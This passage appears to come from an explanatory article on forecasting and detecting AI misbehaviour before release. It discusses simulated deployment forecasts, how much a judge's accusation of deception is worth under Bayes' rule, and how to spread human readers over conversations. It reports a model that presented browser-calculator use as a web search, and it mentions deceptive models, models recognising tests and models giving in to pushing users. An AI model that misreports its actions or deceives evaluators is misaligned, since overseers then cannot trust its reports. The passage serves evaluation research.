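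To make its test conversations realistic, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates of misbehaviour differed from the rates after release by a median factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those in traditional evaluations.

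The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and overall they were no better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, say this is partly because many of the rates had changed little. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption for eight. Its largest error was a factor of 21, for how often the model used the browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

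Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this option. OpenAI reports an average error of 2.44-fold with public chats and 1.75-fold with its own recent data. Even with its own data, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

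### What an accusation is worth

A judge who says that a model is deceptive may be right or may have raised a false alarm, and the balance depends on how common deceptive models are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of systems are deceptive and that a judge is right 56.6% of the time about both kinds, borrowing the score of the festival visitors whom Candussio and colleagues studied. Out of 1,000 systems, the judge would reach these verdicts:

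| | Deceptive systems | Honest systems |
|---|---|---|
| Accused | 28 | 412 |
| Cleared | 22 | 538 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Only 28 of the 440 accused systems, or 6.4%, are deceptive. An accusation raises the probability of deception from 5% to 6.4%, and a clean verdict lowers it to 3.9%. The judge would have to be right more than 95% of the time about both deceptive and honest systems for one accusation to make deception more likely than not.

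The same result follows from *Bayes' rule* in its odds form, which multiplies the odds before the verdict by a *likelihood ratio*. Here the ratio is the chance that the judge accuses a deceptive system divided by the chance of accusing an honest one, which is 0.566/0.434, or 1.3. The odds of deception start at 1 to 19, so an accusation raises them to 1.3 to 19.

This calculation can be wrong because accuracy may differ between honest and deceptive systems. A cautious judge might accuse only 5% of honest systems and catch 18.2% of deceptive ones. That judge's average accuracy is also 56.6%, but an accusation would raise the probability of deception to 16%. Accusations from someone who accuses 90% of both deceptive and honest systems provide no evidence. We can't tell from the festival score which kind of judge the visitors were, because they chose between two agents and knew that one was the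 liar.

Several accusations of deception are stronger evidence than one, but only if the judges reached them independently. If the initial probability of deception is 5%, deception becomes more likely than not once accusations outnumber verdicts of no deception by twelve. But if twelve accusers all reacted to the same hedging phrase in the same transcript, their verdicts together may be little stronger as evidence than a single accusation.

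Kaur weighs clean test results in the same way. A run of 520 clean trials shifts the odds nearly 14-fold towards a model failing 0.5% of the time rather than 1%. The same run shifts the odds only 1.3-fold towards a failure rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%, about as much as one festival visitor's verdict.

### One long chat, many short ones or many readers

Suppose a company can pay for 100 readings of a model's conversations. The model fails in 1% of conversations, and each reader notices a failure half the time, independently of other readers.

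| Plan | Chance that someone notices a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 people read the same conversation | 1% |
| Two people read each of 50 conversations | 31% |
| One person reads each of 100 conversations | 39% |

Having many people read one conversation reduces uncertainty about the readers. It is a good way to decide whether that conversation contains a mistake, or whether people generally prefer one answer to another, but it provides only one sample of the model's behaviour.

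Spreading the readers over many short conversations reduces uncertainty about how the model behaves from one occasion to the next. The conversations have to vary in the ways that real use varies, because 100 versions of one tenancy question would mostly test the same ability. This plan also produces more false alarms. If readers wrongly flag 5% of clean conversations, the company can expect about five false alarms, so it should keep some money for a second reader to check each flagged conversation.

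A long conversation can show behavior that no number of two-message chats would reveal, such as a model gradually slipping out of a character it was told to play, or giving in when the user keeps pushing. But its messages depend on one another, so Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as a single trial if each one builds on the last. To learn how often a model breaks down after an hour, a tester has to hold many hour-long conversations, each started from the beginning.
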